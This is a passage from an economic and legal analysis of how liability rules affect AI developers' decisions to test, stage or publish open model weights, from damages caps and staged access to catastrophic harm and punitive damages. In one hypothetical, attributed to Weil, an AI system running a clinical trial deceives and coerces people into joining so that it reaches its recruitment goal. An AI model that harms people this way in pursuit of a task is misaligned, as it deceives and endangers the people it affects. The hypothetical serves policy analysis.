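Frakes and Jena also studied limits on damages for pain and suffering, which nearly thirty states have adopted. These limits make losing a lawsuit cheaper without changing what a doctor must do to win one. They had almost no measurable effect on the quality of care. At one end of the 95% confidence interval, having no limit was associated with only 2% fewer in-hospital deaths from the selected conditions.

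The contrast suggests that telling people what the law expects can change their conduct more than raising the penalty for a breach. Frakes and Jena reason that when doctors set their own standard through custom, fear of liability improves care mainly because doctors worry that a court will misread the custom. A limit on damages should weaken that worry and reduce care. Care hardly changed, so the worry probably had little effect, which bears directly on Craswell and Calfee's model. However, doctors usually have insurance against the financial loss, which must weaken their response. A developer with no insurance could react much more strongly.

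If doctors stopped practising where the standard of care rose, that would be the closest medical equivalent of withholding a model. *The Effect of Malpractice Law on Physician Supply* starts from the theory that doctors move to places where the law favors their kind of medicine. *The Impact of National Medical Liability Standards on Local Access* reports that in regions with few surgeons, the switch to national standards left the total number of doctors unchanged but increased the share who were surgeons. The mix did not change in regions that already had many surgeons. These findings may not carry over to open weights, because a doctor can adapt to a new standard more easily than a publisher of open weights can adapt to one that requires monitoring.

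These reforms changed whose customs counted, but may not have made the standard less vague. For open weights, the results are encouraging for rules that spell out which tests to run. They also suggest that if courts judged open developers by the customs of closed ones, and open developers moved as far towards those customs as doctors moved towards national practice, some would stop publishing weights.

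### Liability as a reason not to test

Testing is one of the few precautions a developer of open weights can take before release. But Ramakrishnan explains that a company that studies its product's dangers may create evidence for people who later sue it. The results can help show that the product caused an injury. They can also show that the company knew of the risk, which may persuade a jury to add punitive damages. Lawyers know this problem well from lawsuits over toxic chemicals.

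Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous ability that would cause 100 of harm. A test costing 1 would reveal it. The developer could then spend 10 on a repair that cuts the harm to 40. Testing reduces the expected total cost to society from 20 to 11. The table shows the developer's own expected costs under strict liability.

| What victims can prove and recover | No test | Test and repair |
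|---|---|---|
| Every victim can prove the cause | 20.0 | 11.0 |
| 30% can prove it without test records, 80% with them | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| The same, with damages doubled for a known risk | 6.0 | 15.8 |

Under strict liability, the developer tests only in the first row. Ignorance is no defence, but victims must still prove which product hurt them. Ramakrishnan therefore considers strict liability at most a partial solution, and thinks it may make matters worse because evidence of causation would cost the company more. A legislature could abolish punitive damages to avoid the outcome in the last row, but the developer would still prefer not to test, and deterrence would be weaker in other cases.

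Negligence can reward testing if courts treat it as part of reasonable care. With the same figures, a developer that tested, made the repair and then owed nothing would expect to spend 3, compared with 6 if it didn't test and 30% of victims could still win. But a jury might treat the test report as proof that the developer knew its model was dangerous and published it anyway. If that verdict doubled damages, and 80% of victims could now prove that the model caused their harm, the developer would test only if it put the chance of such a verdict below about 23%. A vague standard therefore discourages testing as well as release.

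The lawsuit by Adam Raine's family against OpenAI shows how a testing record can be used both against a developer and in its defense. The family alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and cited a safety scorecard it had published. Large developers publish many test results, so fear of lawsuits doesn't stop all testing. It may have more effect on choices that outsiders can't see, such as whether to investigate a worrying result further or write down what an engineer suspects.

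Open release makes it harder for a developer to stay ignorant of its model's risks, because independent researchers can examine the weights. But the developer cannot repair copies already in circulation, so it has less to gain than a closed developer from studying harm after release, and just as much to fear from what it finds.

Legislators could change these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for and disclose the harm they cause, or that don't hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors might have to pay personally if the company had no such evaluators. Ramakrishnan also suggests penalties for a developer that omitted a precaution used by a comparable company, if the omission plausibly led to catastrophic harm. If "comparable" companies included closed developers, a publisher of open weights could face penalties for lacking the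 monitoring that openness makes impossible.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any of this would be enough and wants the law to require developers to investigate their models, with independent experts or officials checking the work before anyone gets hurt. This is a change of emphasis from a 2024 newspaper article in which Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI and suggested that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared.

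AI Frontiers, which strongly favors open release, would accept a milder version if necessary. Under it, developers of frontier models would get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with a government institute and record why they decided to release the model.

Under compulsory testing, developers can't choose to stay ignorant, but how courts will use the results remains uncertain. In the example, a developer forced to test would face expected costs of 15.8 in the worst case, and might withhold a useful model to avoid them. Legislators could prevent this by making an approved evaluation and a documented release decision strong evidence of reasonable care, while keeping full liability for developers that hid or ignored what they found. The evaluation would have to be demanding, because a weak one would also protect careless developers.

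## When does liability lead to staged release instead of full release?

Some of a model's dangers appear only after many people have used it, no matter how demanding the tests before release. A developer can look for these dangers by first running the model as a closed service and publishing the weights later. If it discovers a serious danger in the meantime, it can keep the model closed, which is no longer possible once people have downloaded the weights.

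### The value of waiting

Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now, or offer closed access for a year and then decide whether to publish them. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars. Open weights would bring society gains of 30 in the first year and 80 afterwards, while closed access would bring gains of 6 and then 24 and cause no harm. The open model has a 75% chance of being fairly safe, causing harm of 4 in the first year and 16 afterwards, and a 25% chance of being dangerous, causing harm of 40 and then 160.

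Publishing now brings total gains of 110 and expected harm of 65, so society gains 45. Staying closed for good brings only 30. A simple comparison of the two therefore favours publishing. But if a year of closed access would reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer could publish only if it turned out to be safe, and society would expect to gain

6 + 0.75 × (80 − 16) + 0.25 × 24 = 60

Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value." Waiting has option value because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. If the developer could publish now and withdraw a dangerous model after a year, society would gain 71, and there would be no reason to wait.

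The developer also has to learn something by waiting. If the closed year revealed nothing, the developer would publish afterwards at the same odds, and waiting would be worth only 34. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the year has at least a 42% chance of revealing the truth. A closed service may fall short of that because it shows how people misuse a model with its safeguards in place, not what they would do after removing them. The developer can partly make up for this by paying experts to attack a version without safeguards.

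*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes two earlier papers that reach opposite conclusions about delay. Acemoglu and Lensman found a reason to wait when knowledge about the risk of disaster arrives with time, regardless of what anyone does. Joshua Gans found a reason to spread AI faster when that knowledge comes from using it and people can still stop. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, similarly says that the only proper way to address the risks is "to ship product and learn". Open weights don't fully match either paper's assumptions, because much of the knowledge comes from use but nobody can stop that use after release. Offering closed access first lets a developer learn from use while keeping control of the model.

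### Would a developer facing liability wait?

Suppose the developer itself would earn 20 in the first year and 40 afterwards from open weights, or 5 in the first year and 20 afterwards from closed access. In the negligence column, the developer has tested properly and courts look only at precautions. In the last column, the developer pays for all harm but believes the chance of danger is 5%, not 25%.

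| Plan | Society | Developer, negligence | Developer, strict liability | Optimistic developer, strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 45 | 60 | −5 | 31 |
| Closed for a year, then publish if safe | 60 | 40 | 28 | 28.8 |
| Stay closed | 30 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Under this form of negligence, the developer publishes at once, because waiting would only teach it about harm to other people, which it doesn't pay for. Under strict liability, a developer with accurate beliefs waits, as it should. But it would gain little from publishing, because most of the gains go to others. If publishing also brought legal costs of more than 4, the developer would keep the weights closed even after learning that the model was safe.

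The optimistic developer publishes at once under strict liability too, in this example whenever it puts the chance of danger below about 6%. Such optimism is the central difficulty in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. Their developer first chooses how many people may use an algorithm. The more people use it, the more likely everyone is to learn how harmful it is. The developer then decides whether to release it widely. If the developer and society hold the same beliefs about the risk, a tax equal to the actual harm, which works like strict liability, leads to the right amount of testing and the right release decision. If the developer is more optimistic, it expects to pay less than society expects to lose, so it releases too readily.

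A regulator can't reliably correct for this by charging optimistic developers more in advance, because it can't observe what developers believe, and optimists would pretend to be pessimists to get the lower rate. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a two-stage rule. The regulator first either allows full release or requires a trial with a limited group. If it requires a trial, it then uses the results to decide whether to permit wider release.

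Their case for regulation over liability rests on developers being optimists, which seems plausible, since people who doubt that a technology is safe are less likely to build it. But their developer is also a monopolist that charges users everything the algorithm is worth to them, so its release has no external benefits, whereas a release of free weights has many. Optimism leads a publisher of free weights to release too early, and the benefits it cannot collect lead it to release too late or never, so the two errors partly offset each other. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, include external benefits and reach a conclusion close to Hylton's. They would use liability to discourage excessive experimentation when an activity's benefits to others are small, and remove liability when those benefits are large. Their model also lets people withdraw an activity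 after enough bad news, which publishers of weights cannot do.

Negligence could lead to staged release if courts treated waiting as a precaution. In the example, waiting costs society 38 in lost gains but avoids 53 of expected harm, so publishing at once fails the Hand formula. A developer that waited and published after good news would owe nothing, and would expect to keep 40. Even the optimistic developer would wait, expecting to keep 44 rather than the 31 it would expect from publishing at once. But if courts charged it only for the harm that waiting would have prevented, it would publish at once and expect to keep 46. A court would have to estimate, years later, how likely the danger had looked and how much a year of closed access would have revealed. In the Gilead case, the Supreme Court of California was reluctant to let juries judge when a company should have brought a drug to market.

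### Gans's model of a bank and an attacker

Waiting can also help defenders prepare if the developer gives them early access. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Mythos was too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic limited access to a small group of major technology companies to give defenders time to strengthen their systems. Banks and infrastructure operators were also among the early users, according to AEI, an American think tank. No statute made Anthropic liable for what attackers might do with Mythos, so developers evidently have reasons besides statutory liability to stage a release.

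In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) asks how to combine such a head start with liability. In the paper, a bank and an attacker search the bank's software for flaws that neither knows about. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. The bank may get the AI model before the attacker does, and the time between is its defensive window.

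In this model, the bank bears the liability, not the AI developer. The bank's share of the loss from a breach determines how hard it searches. Gans looks for the combination of liability and release date that is best for society, and does not model a developer who chooses the date under threat of lawsuits. The results therefore concern how to make a head start useful, and they give only indirect guidance on whether suing developers would produce one.

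Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability, even though full liability makes the bank count the whole loss, because the attacker reacts. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly will hurry to find one first. The bank then spends more on defence, but some of that spending only offsets the attacker's extra effort.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. A breach would cost $100 million, and the bank can spend an extra $6 million on searching. The extra search cuts the chance of a breach from 20% to 12% if the attacker doesn't hurry, and from 24% to 16% if the attacker does. Either way, it prevents $8 million of expected loss. A bank that pays the whole loss will therefore buy the extra search, but a bank that pays half will not, because it would save only $4 million.

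Under half liability, the attacker has no reason to hurry, and society's expected loss is $20 million. Under full liability, the attacker hurries, and society's expected loss rises to $22 million, made up of $16 million from breaches and $6 million in search costs. The bank's decision is sensible given what the attacker does, but society would have been better off with half liability.

Now suppose the bank gets the model six months before the attacker does, and the chance of a breach is then 15% without the extra search and 5% with it. The table shows the expected loss plus the cost of the extra search, in millions of dollars.

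| Release | Half liability | Full liability |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 20 | 22 |
| Six-month head start | 15 | 11 |

Gans finds that a longer head start warrants at least as much liability as a shorter one, because strong incentives are most useful while the attacker is shut out. If the head start is long enough, full liability is best. Gans derives these results for cases where the bank's initial exposure is small, so they may not hold for a hospital whose old software is full of flaws.

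A head start also delays everyone else's access to the model. Suppose wider availability is worth V million dollars a month for two years, and withholding the model avoids all the risk and is worth zero. With the best liability level in each case, immediate release is worth 24V − 20 million dollars and staged release 18V − 11 million. Withholding is best if V is below about 0.6, staged release if V is between 0.6 and 1.5, and immediate release if V is above 1.5. Gans also finds that each of the three can be best, and that a more valuable model can justify both a shorter head start and weaker liability. When AI makes searching more productive for both sides, staged release becomes best in more circumstances, but the head start need not be longer, presumably because the bank also searches its software faster.

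In another paper, Gans does make the AI provider liable. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), liability there works largely through the price that attackers, defenders and ordinary users all pay. A higher price saves resources because attackers and defenders spend less effort while attacks succeed just as often, but it also drives away some productive users. Free weights have no price, so liability can't affect their use in this way. The paper's finding that compensation weakens defence applies to them more easily. If a hospital expected a model's publisher to cover its losses, it would have less reason to use a head start well.

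### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the developer as a player that moves first and commits to a number of weeks during which only defenders may use its new model. A defender and an attacker then race over one or more software flaws for 48 weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from the patch once it ships.

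Each step has a fixed weekly chance of success that depends on the AI model. Nobody can observe these chances directly, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from test results. For example, an attacker using Mythos has an estimated 26% chance each week of writing a working exploit, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

The average time for a step is one divided by its weekly chance. On these estimates, an attacker with Mythos is ready after about 7 weeks, while a defender with Mythos ships a patch after about 10. An attacker with only Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, so the race is roughly even. A head start helps defenders by giving them a better model than attackers have. Upgrading both sides doesn't create this gap, and when Landolt and colleagues moved both from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos, attacks became more frequent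 and the defender's total losses barely changed.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, with two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. Landolt and colleagues also drew 150 sets of plausible estimates for each of four successive model releases. A head start of some length was best in 80% to 95% of the draws.

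The case for a head start is stronger than the case for making it 24 weeks. The best length depends heavily on the cost of delay. There are no public data on this cost, and Landolt and colleagues chose a value from the range in which an intermediate length is best. They also count only the developer's cost of waiting. Including the benefits that ordinary users miss during the delay would shorten the best head start.

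Liability doesn't appear in this model, because the developer already gives the defender's losses the same weight as its own delay costs. But the model's figures can be used to estimate how much liability a self-interested developer would need to face. The 24-week head start improves the defender's position by 3.48 and costs the developer 1.2 in delay, where 1 is the damage from attacking a completely unpatched flaw for a week. Without liability, a developer that considered only its own finances would release at once. It would prefer the 24-week delay only if it expected to pay for more than about 35% of the losses that the head start prevents, though a shorter delay might be worthwhile at a lower share. If victims could trace only a quarter of attacks to the released AI model, even strict liability would not be enough to justify the 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues recognise that a real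 developer may choose too short a head start, and leave the design of better incentives to later work.

### Staged access before open weights

A developer can give defenders a head start before publishing the weights. It should give them access through its own service rather than copies of the weights, because a single leaked copy would permanently end the head start. Unauthorised use of the service is still possible. CSIS's *Who Pays?* mentions reports of such use of Mythos despite heavy restrictions. But a developer that discovers it can close the account.

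Both models assume that the attacker lacks comparable AI until the head start ends. CyberScoop, a security news site, expected limits on access to Mythos to be only a temporary solution, and pointed to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 as a possible match for Anthropic's models. The R Street Institute describes a test in which the start-up Aisle gave eight cheap open-weight models the code containing a flaw that Mythos had found in FreeBSD, an operating system. All eight detected it. This suggests that attackers may not be as far behind as the restrictions imply, though it doesn't show that the eight models matched Mythos, because finding a flaw in the relevant code is much easier than searching a whole system for it. A developer gains less by delaying release if attackers already have a good substitute.

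The end of a head start also matters more for open weights, because only a closed developer can restrict access again if it finds too many systems still exposed. *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that users install every patch within about nine weeks and that the attacker's model stays the same. In practice, some hospitals run devices that nobody will ever patch, and people who download weights can train them further for attacks.

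Unlike the developer in *The Oracle's Gambit*, a publisher of weights should therefore avoid fixing the release date in advance. It could instead publish only once there is evidence that defenders have repaired the most important flaws. This works best for dangers that a patch can remove. If the danger is that a model helps people make biological weapons, the defences may take years to build, and giving defenders a head start of a few months would achieve little.

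## What can liability do about harms larger than a developer can pay for?

A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could do more harm than its developer could pay for. For scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Economists call an injurer judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Such an injurer cannot fully compensate its victims, and it has no financial reason to prevent the part of the harm it cannot pay for.

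### Harm beyond a developer's assets

The standard model comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm exactly like one that does $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Let A be a developer's assets, H the harm from a catastrophe, and p(x) its probability after the developer spends x on care. Society wants to minimise

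x + p(x) × H

but under strict liability, a developer whose assets are smaller than the harm minimises

x + p(x) × A

If the developer's assets, A, are a fortieth of the harm, H, the developer values every reduction in the probability of harm at a fortieth of what it is worth to society. It therefore spends too little on care, and nothing at all if its assets are small enough. It is also too willing to take on the activity. In Shavell's example, an electricity company worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses.

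Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI developer with assets of $5 billion, whose model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. A basic safety regime costing $10 million would cut the chance to 1%, one costing $50 million to 0.5%, and one costing $200 million to 0.1%. The table shows, in millions of dollars, the cost of each regime plus the expected harm, and the cost plus the damages the developer expects to pay under strict liability.

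| Safety regime | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| $10 million | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| $50 million | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| $200 million | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The $200 million regime is best for society, but the developer chooses the $10 million one. Moving to the $50 million regime would cost the developer another $40 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but save it only $25 million in expected damages. The developer would need assets of more than $8 billion to choose the $50 million regime and more than $37.5 billion to choose the $200 million one. A start-up with less than $1 billion in assets would spend nothing.

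The same problem distorts the decision to publish. Suppose closed access is harmless and open release would earn the developer $100 million more, before safety costs. The developer would publish with the $10 million regime, because it expects care and damages to cost it only $60 million. That release benefits society only if other people gain more than $1.9 billion from it.

Some precautions make a catastrophe smaller without making it less likely, and strict liability gives a judgment-proof developer no reason to take them. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would do $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable option and $1 trillion under the other. The developer loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable option. This matters for open weights because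 a developer that keeps its model closed may be able to cut off an attacker partway through an attack.

### How far negligence can help

A developer gains more from taking care under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful developer owes nothing under negligence, while under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. Suppose courts require the $50 million regime. Complying costs the developer $50 million and falling short costs at least $60 million, so it complies, and expected harm drops from $2 billion to $1 billion. Shavell proves this more generally. In his model, some injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm take efficient care under negligence but would take less under strict liability. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence lets a company's lawyers argue to its managers that following the best safety practices offers some protection from bankruptcy.

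On these figures, negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the $50 million regime but not the $200 million one, although Ramakrishnan thinks it does so for both. The developer can choose the $10 million regime, lose every lawsuit and still expect a total cost of $60 million, so no legal standard could make it worthwhile to spend $200 million. Complying with a standard that required the $200 million regime would be cheaper only if the developer had assets of more than $30 billion.

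A court applying the Hand formula correctly would find the $50 million regime negligent, because moving to the $200 million regime costs another $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. The developer would then choose the $10 million regime instead, as it does under strict liability. A court would get more care by requiring only the $50 million regime. But the developer would have to believe in that leniency before the release, and a jury looking back at $200 billion of damage is unlikely to accept less than the ideal level of care. If the $10 million regime is sure to lose in court, the developer chooses the $50 million regime only if it sees at least a 60% chance that a jury will accept it.

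Other economists dispute the ranking itself. Shavell's proof assumes that care takes effort rather than money, but most of what an AI developer does for safety costs money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites Beard's point that limited assets can act as a subsidy for this kind of care, because the money an injurer spends on it might otherwise have gone to victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that when care costs money, strict liability leads to more of it than negligence does. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* models several kinds of precaution and finds that negligence can be worse than strict liability, as good, or better.

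For a rare catastrophe, though, Beard's subsidy is tiny. If the chance of bankruptcy is 1%, a dollar of testing costs the developer about 99 cents. Counting the subsidy lowers the developer's cost under the $10 million regime from $60 million to $59.9 million and doesn't change its choice under either rule. The subsidy matters more to a company that is already likely to fail.

A regulator could require the $200 million regime directly, if it knew what that regime should contain. Shavell notes that safety regulation of this kind, like negligence liability, would still leave the company too willing to take on the activity.

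### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The case shows that the system will harm people to reach its goal, and whoever deployed it could not have been sure that the harm would be so limited.

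If deploying the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the defendant would pay a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy. The injured patients would share this money, on top of their ordinary compensation. Weil gives the formula for one plaintiff's share in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

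N is the expected harm that the developer could never be made to pay for. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total harm that victims can expect to recover for. EP is an elasticity that measures how closely the catastrophic risk is tied to the plaintiff's kind of injury. EP is 1 if precautions that halved the injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity over all the injuries.

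Return to the developer with $5 billion and suppose it publishes weights under the $10 million regime. It could not pay for $195 billion of a $200 billion catastrophe, so N is 1% of that, or $1.95 billion. Suppose criminals also use the model for four smaller attacks, each causing $25 million of damage. Two are break-ins at hospitals, with an elasticity of 0.8, and two are frauds against banks, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.5. Each hospital would receive punitive damages of

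1,950 × (25 / 100) × (0.8 / 0.5) = 780

in millions of dollars, and each bank would receive 195. The four awards add up to $1.95 billion. A developer that expected this before release would bear the whole expected cost of the catastrophe, so it would choose the $200 million regime.

The scheme works only if smaller cases are common enough. If the chance of any smaller attack were only one in ten, the awards would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect, and the developer couldn't pay the resulting $19.5 billion. Weil accepts this limit in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times what a developer can insure if there are 1,000 smaller cases for every catastrophe, but only ten times if there are ten. A developer that can pay $5 billion would have to face about 40 smaller cases for every catastrophe to cover a $200 billion harm.

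Weil is also inconsistent about CT. He defines it as expected harm but then describes estimating the harm the system has actually done. If the smaller attacks have an even chance of happening, a developer charged for actual harm would expect to pay half of N. Using expected harm would correct this by doubling the awards when attacks happen.

A developer might also work hard to prevent the smaller cases while leaving the catastrophic risk alone. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and answers that courts should give the elasticity a lot of weight, so that a developer gains little from preventing injuries unrelated to the catastrophe. But if the developer prevents every smaller injury, there will be no injured person to sue it. This seems less likely with open weights, because the developer can't stop criminals from using the model for ordinary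 crimes. However, those crimes may be poor evidence about the worst risks. Filtering virology out of the training data would make a biological attack less likely but wouldn't protect hospital computers from hackers, so a jury could learn little about the risk of an epidemic from a hacked hospital.

Weil presumes that a company will withdraw a system that has revealed a dangerous flaw. A company offering closed access can do so, which means the warning case itself also reduces the danger. Public weights cannot be withdrawn, so punitive damages can reduce the danger only if the prospect of paying them influences the developer before release.

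Juries would struggle to estimate N. Weil suggests that expert evaluators could list the ways a model might cause a catastrophe and, for each, estimate how likely the model is to be capable of it and, if capable, to do it. He argues that juries need only be roughly right on average. But small differences of opinion would have enormous effects. In the AXRP interview, the host said that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion, and a chance of one in a hundred million is a loss of $800 million. Our developer would go bankrupt in the first case and survive in the second, and it is hard to see how a jury could test which estimate was right.

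American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, while Weil wants them available even against a developer that took reasonable care. The Constitution also limits how far such awards can exceed ordinary compensation. Calandrillo (2012) discusses a limit of about ten times, but the formula would give each hospital in the example 31 times its compensation. Under that limit, the four awards would total $890 million, less than half of what the formula requires. Weil told AXRP that he doesn't expect courts to make the change on their own. He pointed out that they had not followed Polinsky and Shavell, much more prominent economists, who argued that punitive damages should make up for the injurer's chance of escaping liability. He has more hope for state legislatures, which could remove the recklessness requirement and warn companies in advance.

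### A bill for catastrophic harm

Legislators could instead impose strict liability for the catastrophe itself. In July, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis 2026) presented the Future of Life Institute's model bill for doing this. The bill would apply when an AI model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500 or does more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months, or when it significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The thresholds for deaths and property damage are equivalent if a life is valued at $10 million. Only developers that have carried out a training run of more than about 10²⁶ calculations would be liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also written a companion bill for smaller harms, based on ordinary product liability.

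Liability jumps at the $1 billion threshold. A careful developer might owe nothing for $990 million of damage but the full amount for $1.01 billion, so it has too strong a reason to keep harm just below the threshold. Victims face the same jump, since a hospital that lost $20 million might be able to use the bill only if other victims' losses brought the year's total above $1 billion. Our developer would also treat a $5 billion catastrophe and a $200 billion one alike, so the bill would make it bear the full cost of harm only between $1 billion and $5 billion.

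The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes harm too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. Yet the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. Whether compulsory insurance could fill this gap is a separate question. The bill also lets a state attorney general seek civil penalties, but once damages exceed a developer's assets, a penalty adds no deterrence and may take money that would otherwise go to victims.

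Without such a requirement, the bill could reduce care. Suppose courts currently apply negligence and require the $50 million regime. If victims can prove carelessness more than 80% of the time, our developer meets that standard. Under the bill, it would have to pay for a catastrophe even if it had been careful, so it would go back to the $10 million regime and expected harm would double to $2 billion. If victims can prove carelessness between 20% and 80% of the time, the developer chooses the $10 million regime with or without the bill. If they can prove it less than 20% of the time, the developer spends nothing under negligence, and the bill would cut expected harm from $4 billion to $2 billion.

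The case for the bill thus depends heavily on how hard negligence is to prove. The institute calls the burden impossible because developers hold the evidence about a model's design, training and safety. Open weights reduce this problem somewhat because anyone can test them, but outsiders still can't see what the developer knew or which precautions it rejected. The bill would help more with wealthy developers, since one with $200 billion would bear the whole loss and choose the $200 million regime.

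The bill makes frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm, whenever it occurs, but a separate clause on open weights covers only "reasonably foreseeable" harm within five years of release. If courts apply only this clause to published weights, a developer could reduce its liability by publishing. If they also apply the general rule, the clause's limits have little effect. The bill is unclear on this point, though a court might well prefer the reading that gives the limits a purpose.

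If developers are liable only for foreseeable harm, they would probably still be liable for a large cyberattack, since it is well known that criminals misuse open models. They might not be liable for a disaster caused by model behaviour that nobody had predicted. Limiting liability in this way could also discourage testing, because a developer that discovers a danger can hardly claim afterwards that it was unforeseeable.

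The five-year limit might exclude little of the harm from hacking, because attackers move on to newer models, but it might exclude much of the harm from knowledge of how to make a pathogen. If the risk from our developer's model were spread evenly over ten years, the limit would halve the developer's expected damages. The developer would then need assets of $16 billion, rather than $8 billion, before it chose the $50 million regime. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury, so a claim could reach court long after the release, when the developer might have much less money.

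The bill does make more money available to victims when several frontier developers contributed to a model, because a victim could collect the full damages from any of them. Suppose a company with $500 billion publishes weights, and a frontier developer with $5 billion adapts them and causes a $200 billion catastrophe. The richer company could have to pay nearly all of it, because it could recover little from the bankrupt developer. This gives rich developers a strong reason not to publish. Someone who removes a model's safeguards on a few rented computers would not be a frontier developer and would owe nothing under the bill, though other laws might apply.

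Friedman would go further and make the whole industry share the excess. If a frontier company caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, the others would pay the rest in proportion to their riskiness, estimated by a formula from factors such as computing power, model size and revenue. Each company would then have a reason to watch the others and share safety tools. In our example, the other companies would face $195 billion of damages, which could exceed their combined assets if they were small. They would also have good reason to press a competitor not to publish weights, even if the release would benefit society, because they would share the risk and gain nothing from the free model.

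### When no court could act

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit or no working court to hear it. The developer's wealth would then make no difference, and no insurance policy would pay out. If the $200 billion catastrophe in the example were of this kind, the developer would expect to pay no damages under any liability rule and have no financial reason to buy even the $10 million regime. Its owners and staff might die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but they would bear only a tiny part of the total loss.

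Weil gives the example of a company that has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million a life, the expected loss to everyone else is $80 billion, without counting future generations. Only a charge or restriction that applies beforehand could change the company's decision. Punitive damages would act as such a charge if smaller cases were likely to come first. If not, Weil accepts that governments may need to approve models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. For open weights, officials would have to decide before publication and judge how the model would behave once users had removed its safeguards.

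## Does liability work when the harms are small and scattered?

A developer can also escape paying for harm when each victim loses too little to sue. Suppose scammers use an open-weight model to take $200 from each of a million people. The losses total $200 million, but no victim has lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer, so the developer may never face a claim.

### When a claim costs more than the loss

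A victim has a financial reason to sue only if the expected award is larger than the cost of suing. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, estimated that cost at $5,000, based on twenty hours of a lawyer's work at $250 an hour. At that cost, even a victim certain to win would have no financial reason to sue over a smaller loss. A victim with a one-in-four chance of proving which model the scammers used would need to have lost more than $20,000. Small claims courts are cheaper, but a claim against a developer would usually need expert evidence about the model.

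A victim's incentive to sue also differs from the lawsuit's benefit to society. The victim compares the award with their own legal costs, which are only about half of what the two sides spend. The main benefit to society is that other injurers take more care because they expect to be sued.

Victims can therefore bring too few lawsuits or too many. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident costs the victim $1,000, and a $10 precaution would cut its probability from 10% to 1%. Suing costs $3,000 and defending costs $2,000. Victims don't sue, so injurers don't take the precaution, and the expected loss is $100. If victims did sue, injurers would take the precaution and the total expected cost, including legal costs, would fall to $70. In another example, the victim loses $10,000 and no precaution is possible. Victims sue every time, which adds $5,000 in legal costs without preventing any accidents.

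Suppose the developer in the scam example could spend $10 million on a precaution that cut the number of victims from a million to 100,000. This would reduce the total cost to society from $200 million to $30 million, but a developer that expects no claims has no financial reason to do it. Separate lawsuits, however, could cost society far more than the precaution saves. If each of the 100,000 remaining victims sued, at a combined cost to all involved of $10,000 a case, the legal bill would be $1 billion. Under a negligence rule that worked perfectly, the threat of lawsuits would be enough, because the developer would take the precaution and nobody would have a valid claim. Real courts are imperfect, so society needs a cheaper way to bring many claims at once, or someone other than the victims to bring them.

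### Multiplying the damages

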